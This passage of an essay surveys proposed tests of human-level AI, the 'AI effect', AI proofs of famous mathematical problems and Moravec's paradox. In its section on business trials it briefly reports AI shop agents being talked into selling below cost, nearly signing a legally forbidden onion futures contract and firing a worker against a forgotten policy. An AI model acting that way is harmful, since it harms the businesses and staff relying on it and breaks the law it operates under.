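In a published reply, one critic objected that the comment treats people and language models as two black boxes and compares their outputs. The critic considered this unfair because our concept of intelligence comes from human minds, which nobody fully understands, while engineers designed the models to predict text and know the principle on which they work. This objection matters to anyone who agrees with Block that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, or with Searle, whose Chinese room was meant to show that a program can converse without understanding. It doesn't count against a definition based on performance, because knowing how engineers trained a model doesn't tell us what it can do.

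On performance, whether Chen and colleagues' conclusion is right depends on which standard is reasonable. By Nilsson's employment test, it was premature, because AI agents could still complete only a small share of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The agents' rising scores on that index are better evidence of progress toward human level than another win at the imitation game would be.

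## Tests proposed to replace the Turing test

Critics proposed replacements for the Turing test, including Nilsson's employment test, long before language models began to pass short versions of it. Most of the other replacements also judge a machine by what it does, and each is meant to fix a particular fault in Turing's test.

### Perception and action

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought that typed conversation left out too much, because people also recognize, handle and describe real objects. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) therefore proposed the Total Turing Test, which only a robot could take. The robot must be able to do everything people can do in the world, in a way that people can't distinguish from how a human does it. It doesn't have to look human, because Harnad thought film audiences were already used to lovable robot heroes.

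Harnad required a machine to do everything a human can because a theory that explains only one ability is too easy to get wrong. Endless sets of laws of motion, for example, could fit some objects in some situations, and most of them would fail everywhere else. But nobody could ever finish giving Harnad's test. French, who thought even the typed version too hard, compares it in *Peeking behind the screen* to testing strength by having people lift a 25-tonne rock. Nobody can lift the rock, though anyone who could would certainly be strong.

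Harnad also doubted that a machine could pass the typed test without the abilities needed for the robotic one, because he thought words get their meaning from contact with things. Language models without bodies have since won typed games lasting up to 15 minutes. This is evidence against his view, though he had in mind conversations of any length.

Researchers have tried parts of the larger test. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on three language tasks and three vision tasks, such as detecting objects and estimating colors. None of the six tasks required a machine to handle physical objects. The paper reports that the gap between AI systems and people is narrowing.

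A more practical test grew from a remark by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. In a 2007 interview he doubted that any robot would ever manage to make coffee in a home it had never seen before. Adams and colleagues turned this into a procedure:

1. The robot starts at the door of a typical home and rings or knocks.
2. It explains itself to the householder, who has agreed to the trial but has no connection with the robot's builders.
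3. It finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment.
4. It makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room.

The robot may ask questions, but the householder may not physically help. Adams and colleagues did not say in how many homes it must succeed, but they estimated that a ten-year-old with a week's practice in various homes could do it almost anywhere.

They thought the coffee test would be extremely difficult to cheat on. Builders could store a description of every coffeemaker on the market, but not the movements required in every kitchen. According to MIRI, Google prepared its self-driving car by precisely mapping almost every road in the country. Builders could not prepare that way for a stranger's house.

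Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, suggested in 2012 that we will have created artificial general intelligence when a robot can enrol in a human university, take classes as people do and meet the university's requirements for a degree. MIRI guessed that this was harder than making coffee in someone else's kitchen and easier than the employment test. That order now looks doubtful, because much of a history degree consists of reading and writing, which suit a language model far better than making coffee does. The laboratory sessions of a chemistry degree would suit it less well.

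Adams and colleagues also described a cheaper school test that doesn't require a robot body. The machine appears on a screen in a real high school classroom, and hidden helpers can translate speech and gestures into symbols for it if necessary. Examiners grade its academic progress and survey its classmates about its behavior. No robot is known to have passed either the coffee test or the student test.

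### Trickery

Eugene Goostman and similar chatbots did well with judges by dodging questions and making excuses. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that prevents these tactics. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) covers the test's history.

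A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. The best-known pair begins with "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if we change "large" to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. Only that word has changed, so the reader must be using the knowledge that an object won't fit into a container smaller than itself.

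The examiner chooses one sentence from each pair at random. A crude rule, such as picking the nearer noun, is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50 per cent on average. People score about 95 per cent, and a machine would have to score close to 100 per cent to qualify as human-level.

Levesque excluded sentence pairs that a program could solve by using which words often occur together. For example, he would not allow a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" tend to appear together. This restriction made the pairs hard to write. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote most of the published ones, at about three an hour.

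The only contest took place at an AI conference in 2016. In the qualifying round, six programs attempted 60 pronoun problems that the organizers had collected from existing texts. The best program answered 35 correctly, or 58 per cent. If every pronoun had two possible referents, a program that guessed at random would score at least that well about one time in eight, and at least one of six such programs would do so more than half the time.

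Scores then rose quickly. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result, 57.1 per cent, to 2018. Language models reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019 and 90.1 per cent that November.

Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom organized the challenge, concluded that solving the schemas does not show common sense. They cite a 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and others, which attributed the high scores to lax scoring, clues left in some sentences, and knowledge and reasoning the models had picked up from their enormous training texts. When the researchers corrected for these problems, scores dropped significantly. An earlier study had found that simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set. In one, a storm blows a tree through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, a word associated more with roofs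 than with trees.

Several people had predicted this. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that a prize would attract clever engineers to one narrow kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, built the first program that did much better than chance.

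Later language models have much more common sense than those of 2019, but the schemas can hardly measure the difference, because the 2019 models already scored 90 per cent and people scored 95 per cent.

### Originality

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a test based on Ada Lovelace's view that a machine cannot originate anything. A machine passes their Lovelace test if it meets these conditions:

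- It produces something, such as a story.
- It can repeat the process, so the result is not a fluke caused by faulty hardware.
- Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the result.

Whether a language model passes depends on what counts as an explanation. On a loose reading, it passed years ago, because its designers can't give an illuminating account of why it chose one rhyme over another. But they could print out every calculation that led to the rhyme, and if that counts as an explanation, no computer program can pass. On the loose reading, a machine can pass because it is hard to understand, but Turing's sixteen-figure program showed that a machine can be unpredictable without being original.

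Mark Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 test, from 2014, drops the original Lovelace test's requirement that the machine's designers be unable to explain its output. A human evaluator asks the machine for a particular kind of creative work and can add any requirements they can state in ordinary language. For example, the evaluator might ask for a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rejects requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. Each time the machine succeeds, the evaluator makes a harder request. The machine's score is the average number of requests it satisfies before failing, which lets researchers compare machines without a fixed pass mark.

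Language models now meet requests like the one about the cat every day. A good score would show that a machine can combine ideas on request, including combinations its builders could not have prepared. It would not show that the stories were good, because the evaluator only has to agree that they meet the requirements.

### Expertise

The average interrogator in Turing's test can't tell whether an answer about astrophysics is right. In 2003 Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that imitate experts, proposed using specialists as both the judge and the human player. The machine would compete with a leading scientist, engineer or doctor, such as a member of the US National Academy of Sciences. A judge of similar standing would set both players problems, ask for explanations and then try to identify the machine. The machine would compete in three fields and succeed if the judge in any one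 of them could not reliably identify it.

This test is much narrower than Turing's game, since a program that knew only molecular biology could pass. Like Turing's game, it can also fail a machine for thinking differently from a person. The OpenAI model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof clearly has mathematical expertise, but a judge might recognize it as a machine by its speed.

No trial with players of this rank seems to have taken place. The blind comparisons in OpenAI's GDPval are a partial substitute, but the experts judged which work was better, not which was done by a human, and they could not question either author.

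### Practical effect

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was more interested in what a machine could achieve than in whether it was intelligent. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), he proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. The AI would have to design products, negotiate with manufacturers and run the marketing. People could approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents.

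Suleyman thought a machine might pass this test in as little as two years. He called such a machine "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI, so he did not offer the test as a standard for human-level AI. It would be a strange standard because hardly anyone can multiply their money by ten in a few months. A machine could also pass by luck, especially if its owner ran many copies and reported only the best result.

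Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a smaller trial, in which the company's model Claude ran a shop in its San Francisco office. The first version lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. The second used newer models and better tools, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Few weeks then ended at a loss, but Claude still needed a great deal of human help and nearly agreed to a contract on the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids.

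Andon Labs, a startup that worked on the shop with Anthropic, then tried larger businesses. It opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 with $21,000 and a manager based on Google's Gemini. Within about a month, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. People made the coffee, while the agent arranged permits and advertised for staff. The agent also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that weren't used in anything on the menu.

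The startup's San Francisco store is closer to Suleyman's test, because the agent in charge received $100,000, according to *World's first AI store manager*. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the agent dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. By September the store was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose in the store except marketing for the startup, so it may not be a very serious attempt at retail.

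The most recent trial is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), three leading models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours without human help.

| Model | Sales in all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
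| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. An agent that left all its money in the bank would have beaten every model. Rohrer's *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* gives a similar example, in which a company that measures its success by how few injuries are reported does best if nobody works.

All fifteen businesses lost money, but they ran for only 77 hours, far less than the few months Suleyman's test allows, and many sound businesses lose money in their first week. The results are better evidence about how to score such trials than about whether a model could eventually pass his test. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending business for a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra finished that benchmark with an average of about $15,500, although a later version of the model sold nothing in the 77-hour trial.

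### Exams made for people

Davis argues in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* that a good result on a test designed for people means much less for a machine than for a person. Schools and employers already have thousands of carefully designed tests, so using them is an appealing alternative to inventing new ones for machines.

Examiners grade their questions by how hard people find them, but different questions are hard for machines. A program from around 2020 might correctly answer a New York school exam question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, yet be unable to say whether a watermelon can be folded.

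Machines may also fail after changes that no person would notice. In one experiment, an accidental blank space at the end of a line caused GPT-3 to miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

Exams rarely test basic common sense, because examiners can assume that people have it. No exam rewards a candidate for writing "I don't know", although knowing when to stop and ask is important in most jobs. Davis also worries about rare but absurd errors. A few hundred questions may not reveal a mistake that a machine makes once in ten thousand cases, but that mistake could be disastrous once the machine is in use.

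A new exam suggests that Davis's first two points still hold to some extent, although his examples are old and models have improved enormously since. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes the exam's 544 prompts as simple, everyday questions that a model should get right every time. Kelly and colleagues, who built the exam, found that the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The models' average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants.

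### Cohen's criteria for a good challenge

In 2005 the computer scientist Paul Cohen described what makes a challenge useful to researchers. He compared failing the Turing test to receiving a rejection letter after a job interview, because neither explains what went wrong. He wanted challenges with clear, repeatable scoring, informative failures and a series of steps, each only slightly out of reach. He also wanted tests to be long enough for machines to make revealing mistakes and easy for organizers to change.

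Cohen's most distinctive criterion was universal scope. He preferred a program that badly summarizes any children's book to one that brilliantly analyzes only *Romeo and Juliet*. One test he proposed was for machines to write a five-page report on any subject, which language models now do routinely.

His criteria give very different results for the Winograd schemas and the coffee test.

| Criterion | Winograd schemas | Coffee test |
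|---|---|---|
| Clear, cheap scoring | Yes, a computer can mark the answers | Success is obvious, but each trial needs a robot and a willing household |
| Informative failures | No, a wrong answer is only the wrong noun | Yes, observers can see whether it got lost or spilled the water |
| A series of steps | Not built in | Easy to add, starting with a familiar kitchen |
| Room for revealing mistakes | Very little | Plenty |
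| Easy to change | No, good pairs are hard to write | Yes, by going to another house |
| Universal scope | Many subjects, but one kind of question | One chore, but it combines many abilities |

Winograd schemas are clearly better than the Turing test only in how they are scored. That was probably enough to make them popular, since anyone with a computer could try them right away.

### Why the easiest tests to score are the easiest to pass

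To score a test easily, an examiner has to fix the form of the questions and what counts as success. Developers then know exactly what to prepare for, and they may find a way to pass without the general ability the test was supposed to detect. Davis describes a set of sentence pairs in which programs had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first. Programs could often get the answer without reading the first sentence, because the people who wrote contradictory second sentences tended to use the word "not".

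| Test | Pass mark | Machines in 2026 | What might be enough to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Turing Test | Nobody can tell it from a person in anything people do | Not passed | Nothing less than full human ability |
| Coffee test | Coffee served in an unfamiliar home | No known pass | General skill at housework |
| Robot college student | A degree | No known pass | Academic ability and a capable body |
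| Winograd schemas | Close to 100% | Near human level since 2019 | Word associations and memory |
| Lovelace test | The designer can't explain the result | Depends on what counts as an explanation | Being hard to understand |
| Lovelace 2.0 | None fixed | Models meet many such requests | Skill at creative work to order |
| Feigenbaum's test | One of three expert judges can't identify it | No known trial | Expertise in one field |
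| Suleyman's test | $1 million from $100,000 | No known pass | One good product, or luck |

Only the Total Turing Test avoids the problem completely, but nobody can complete it. The coffee test mostly avoids the problem, though its trials are slow and expensive. Lovelace 2.0 is hard to prepare for because evaluators invent their requests on the spot, but different evaluators may give the same machine different scores.

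A longer list of tasks does not solve the problem by itself, because builders could write a separate program for each task and add a switch to choose among them. Adams and colleagues, who point this out, recommend testing a system on a few dozen related tasks in a setting that its builders have not seen, such as an arbitrary preschool.

In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, Laird, Wray and colleagues acknowledge that broad competence is harder to measure than excellence at one thing. They suggest also recording how much extra knowledge, training or engineering a system needs before it can do a new task. Two machines might make equally good coffee, but if one needs a month of reprogramming before it can make tea, it is much further from human level. Examiners can learn this only if the builders disclose how they prepared the machine, which a company selling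 it may not want to do.

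## Whether the standard moves each time a machine meets it

In 2019 language models nearly matched people on the Winograd schemas, and researchers then concluded that the schemas did not measure common sense after all. This looks like the AI effect, in which tasks stop counting as signs of intelligence once machines can do them. If people treated every standard this way, no machine could ever reach human level. But some tasks are poor signs of general ability, and we may discover this only when a machine succeeds at them.

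### Tesler's remark and McCorduck's account

The best-known statement of the AI effect is a misquotation. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter reported a "theorem" he had heard from the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler wrote in *Adages and Coinages* that his original remark, from about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

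Hofstadter's version, quoted alone, is about a field of research, and it could be true just because engineers stop calling a technique AI when it becomes routine. Tesler's own version is about what people consider intelligence. He explained that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence that only humans supposedly have, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

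In *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. In the 2004 edition she added that other fields absorbed the programs that worked, which left AI researchers with the problems they had not yet solved. This can make AI look like a failure even if nobody changes the standard. Drivers, for example, can stop calling route-finding AI without deciding that it takes no intelligence.

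### Why "requires intelligence" invites revision

Minsky's 1968 formula, that AI does what would require intelligence in people, is especially open to the AI effect. A critic can argue as follows:

1. People say that good chess requires intelligence.
2. This program plays good chess by searching millions of positions, which is not intelligence.
3. Good chess therefore doesn't require intelligence.

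If step 2 is right, the conclusion follows. It doesn't contradict Minsky, who wrote only about tasks done by people. But few critics keep strictly to his wording, because they would then have to count a pocket calculator as AI. Most ask instead whether the task requires intelligence in general, and each new program can change the answer.

People can also take step 2 with almost any program, because engineers can describe any program as computation. Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that whenever researchers work out a piece of intelligence, people say it is just computation. Turing had made a similar point in 1948, that we are less inclined to see intelligence in behavior we can explain.

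Nilsson's employment test doesn't have this weakness. Whether the dishes are clean doesn't depend on how the machine washed them. Someone could still decide that washing dishes was too easy a test, but they would have to argue for that directly, because redescribing the machine wouldn't show it.

### Protecting human distinctiveness, or learning from the result

People may revise a standard because they want humans to remain special, or because they learned something from the machine's success. In people, skill at a hard task is often a sign of other abilities. If a machine has the skill without those abilities, the sign is unreliable for machines. Dropping it is then as reasonable as a doctor dropping a symptom that turns out to be common in healthy people.

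Shortly before ChatGPT became widely known, the psychologists Santoro and Monin tested whether news about AI makes people emphasize what is distinctively human, in studies with about 5,000 participants. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main design. The researchers listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic and recognizing faces, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as humor, morality and love. A survey of 200 people supported this division: they saw only a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the others. About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human.

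People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than people who had read about trees did. In another experiment, just mentioning that AI was improving had the same effect. But, contrary to Santoro and Monin's prediction, participants did not rate the shared attributes as less essential. The researchers called their finding the "AI effect", but it differs from what McCorduck described. The critics she wrote about stopped giving an ability credit once a machine had acquired it, whereas these participants rated logic no lower and love higher. They were also rating what is essential to being human, and someone can think love is essential to that without thinking it is part of intelligence.

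*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) did find a downgrading. Its three experiments, with 920 people, tested a related idea without repeating Santoro and Monin's procedure. In the first, 240 people on the Chinese survey platform Credamo read that robots had a remarkable capacity for thought and action, read that robots had very little, or read nothing. They then rated seven abilities, such as planning and communication, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

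| What participants read | Average rating | Difference from the "remarkable capacity" group, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Robots have a remarkable capacity | 4.65 | – |
| Nothing | 5.01 | 0.46 |
| Robots have very little capacity | 5.20 | 0.59 |

In the second experiment, with 350 people, readers of the two articles differed by about half a standard deviation. They did not differ on emotions, desires and personality. Those who read about capable robots also agreed more that the line between humans and machines was blurring, and this agreement accounted for some of the effect.

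These effects are moderate, but the scale makes them hard to interpret. Someone who has just read that robots plan and communicate well might move planning toward the robot end because it now seems more essential to robots, while still thinking it just as important to humans. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans and did not find a downgrading, so their result is better evidence on this point.

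Exposure to AI can also make people seem less special. Kim and McGill's *AI-induced dehumanization* found that when a machine has social and emotional abilities, people credit it with something like a human mind, and then judge real people, including employees, to be less human. People probably do want to protect human distinctiveness, but that is not their only response to capable machines. Nor can we infer from an experiment's average result why a particular critic gave up a particular standard.

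For individual cases, a better test is whether anyone stated the new standard before a machine met the old one. If someone did, the machine's success can't have been the reason for inventing it. But with enough writers, somebody will have proposed almost any standard in advance, so it also matters whether the people now using it held it earlier. A standard stated afterwards can still be reasonable if the machine's success refuted a belief behind the old one.

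### Chess

Claude Shannon described the AI effect in 1950, about twenty years before Tesler did. He wrote that people generally thought skillful chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force us either to admit that thinking could be mechanized or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon called chess the intellectual game par excellence, and wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". But they cautioned that there might be a trick, a device that was to human chess as the wheel is to the human leg. It would be extremely effective and perhaps very simple, but would teach us nothing about how people think. They saw no such device in sight.

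The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, made a bolder claim in 1976. He wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace of" an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988, and Deep Blue defeated Kasparov in 1997. Good was wrong, because both machines could only play chess and neither led to an ultraintelligent machine.

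The 1958 paper said, 39 years before Kasparov's defeat, that a machine with very different methods would explain little about human thought. Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, was such a machine. Critics who made the same point in 1997 were therefore not inventing an excuse, though the paper had underestimated the chance that such a machine would be built.

Hofstadter's change of mind came later and is a harder case. In 1979 he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, he said he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He was right to change his mind, even though the timing alone would count as moving the goalposts, because he had expected championship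 chess to require general intelligence and Deep Blue had just played at that level without it. He also avoided the mistake of concluding that Kasparov didn't think, by comparing the machine to an aircraft that flies without flapping its wings.

"Brute force" only partly describes Deep Blue. At 200 million positions a second, it could examine about 36 billion in three minutes, a negligible part of a complete search. It therefore had to avoid nearly all the useless search, as Minsky thought an intelligent machine must. Deep Blue's narrowness is a much better reason than its reliance on search to deny that it was close to human level.

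### Famous problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems seemed a safer standard than chess, because no one could look up or search through the answers. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven such problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by the start of 2026 (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). That September, OpenAI released a proof for a second, the Navier–Stokes problem. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of a third, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, and he posted four pages and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof.

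The strongest reaction came between these two results. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, places their statement a week after the Navier–Stokes proof. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, reports that many people online took it as the usual complaint of a profession facing automation, but he considers that reading too dismissive.

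The standard is old, although the timing looks suspicious. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding". *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) had opened with a similar line from Thurston in April. Tao spoke about the goals and values of mathematics at a congress in July, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). The statements from 2026 are weaker evidence than Thurston's, because AI was already solving open problems that spring.

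The standard shows some sign of having shifted within the year. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, from June 2026, describes proofs as giving the highest degree of certainty "as well as imparting understanding". Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* lists Tao and Peter Scholze among those who endorsed it. Both also signed the September statement, which ranks understanding first and treats solutions as a means to it. This is a change of emphasis, and Thurston had used the same ranking decades before.

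Not all mathematicians had shared Thurston's ranking. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, says some mathematicians value understanding mainly as a way to solve problems, while others value problems mainly as a way to understand. He had described this spectrum a quarter-century earlier. For mathematicians at the problem-solving end, a standard based on understanding would be new.

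In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities and journals had rewarded producing papers for decades. This is the best argument for suspecting that the standard moved, because it concerns what mathematicians did rather than what they said. If a profession hires people for proving theorems, it has at least partly accepted theorems as its measure.

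However, the medalists accept that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, and they refer to "AI-conceived ideas". Solving a famous problem, they write, used to be a certain sign of new insights, which mathematicians would then study, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. A machine's proof may contain new insights that no person has yet absorbed. It would then be an excellent measure of what the machine can do but a poor measure of human understanding. The statement therefore fits the learning explanation better than the defensive one, but its signatories revised a measure of progress in mathematics and did not propose a new standard for machine intelligence.

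De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, come closer to changing the standard. They define a proof as something people can share and understand and that gives them insight, and conclude that the AI results fall short. Their article appeared after the Riemann result, and its introduction presents the definition as radical and new. But a similar objection dates to 1979, when the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that nobody could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, and that accepting it would change what "proof" means. Mathematicians mostly accepted the theorem anyway. They also accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and is too much for any individual to fully absorb, as the mathematician Timothy Nguyen points out in the other response that Proofs and Prompts published. Enforcing the requirement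 only against machines looks defensive, because mathematicians have waived it for one another's proofs.

Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, welcomes the AI proofs but diminishes them much as McCorduck's critics did. If celebrated problems turn out not to be especially hard for AI, he writes, we will have discovered that machines with enough computing power can solve what we thought required exceptional human ingenuity. That would show that the problems don't require a human's ingenuity, but not that they require no ingenuity at all, just as Deep Blue's win over Kasparov didn't show that he played without thinking.

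The comparison with the wheel fits the new proofs well. Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how people prove them. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights, and he writes that one of the main motivations for the work has disappeared. Newell, Shaw and Simon's caution applies again, since a machine's success need not explain how people succeed.

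The objection that Deep Blue could only play chess, though, doesn't carry over to Claude, a general-purpose model that writes software and answers questions on almost any subject as well as doing mathematics. But mathematics is still only one part of the range that human-level AI has to cover, and Claude lost money on all five of its online businesses in Andon Labs' trial. We would expect a person who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis to be able to learn to keep a small shop solvent, but we can't yet infer the same about a machine.

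## Whether the early definitions left out the harder abilities

Machines that excel at mathematics can still fail at physical tasks as ordinary as loading a dishwasher. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility (quoted in Arvind Narayanan, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*). This is now called Moravec's paradox. If he was right, definitions based on conversation or on tasks thought to require intelligence may have left out the abilities that are hardest to build.

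### Old skills and new ones

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs for pure reasoning already worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Nearly twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

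Others noticed the same thing. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks suggested that language, expert knowledge and reason are rather simple once a creature can move around and react to a changing world.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are still not very good at it. We hadn't noticed this because until recently nothing else could do it. Seeing and walking don't impress us because nearly everyone can do them. Brooks made the same argument with dates. Fish and other vertebrates appeared about 550 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago, so evolution has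 been shaping vertebrate bodies for over 100,000 times as long as people have been writing.

But the time evolution took is a poor measure of difficulty. A skill might appear late because it is hard to evolve, or because few animals would benefit from it. Brooks considered the rival interpretation that symbols were the crucial invention, because everything sped up after them, and that AI researchers could therefore skip the slow part that came before. He answered that robots based on symbols worked worse than his own, which was reasonable evidence about the robots of 1990 but not about evolution. Narayanan doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill, since human reasoning builds on everything that animal brains had already learned to do.

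The evolutionary argument is more convincing as an explanation of why people are so good at seeing and moving. It implies that "human level" is a very high standard for those skills and a low one for arithmetic. In 1991 Moravec estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

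### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec based his estimates on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand its function fairly well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, calculated as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, each signaling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.
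2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion (10⁹) instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that the computers available to AI researchers ran at about 10⁶ instructions a second until around 1990. That was a thousandth of the speed needed to match the retina alone, which would explain why robots took hours to find a few blocks. McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

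The last step in the calculation is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina. In 1988 Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³ operations a second. With his 1998 figures of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, that method gives only 10¹², so the answer can change a hundredfold with the method of scaling. Grace (2015) cites a far higher figure from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, about 10¹⁸, but theirs is for simulating the brain's individual neurons, while Moravec wanted only an efficient program that did the same job.

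Moravec thought chess supported his estimate. By his measure, machines reached world-champion level with about a thirtieth of a human brain's power, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. This is weak support, since nobody can measure that efficiency independently.

In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers and exceeded 10¹³ operations a second, Moravec's 1988 estimate of a whole brain's computing power. But nobody had a program that would have made them see and move like a person. Moravec was probably right that early robots had far too little computing power, and McCarthy was right that more power would not be enough.

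### Which definitions call for perception or movement

| Early definition | Does it call for perception or movement? |
|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game (1950) | No, by design, because the interrogator sees only typed answers |
| Dartmouth proposal (1955) | Barely, in a hope that machines would form abstractions from sensory data |
| Simon's "any work" (1960) | Yes, both |
| Minsky's formula (1968) | Only where people would need intelligence for them |
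| Newell and Simon's general intelligent action (1975) | Not by name, though many real situations demand both |
| McCarthy's common-sense informatic situation | Not by name, though a machine may have to look for facts itself |
| Nilsson's employment test (2005) | Yes, both, through jobs such as housekeeping cleaner |

Turing's definition left out the harder abilities, and the Dartmouth proposal and Minsky's formula mostly did too, but the two definitions based on work, Simon's and Nilsson's, included them. Nilsson wrote after Moravec, but Simon anticipated much of Moravec's paradox by 28 years when he wrote in 1960 that machines were much further from replacing the eyes, hands and legs than from duplicating the brain's problem-solving.

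### Did the founders choose what they were good at?
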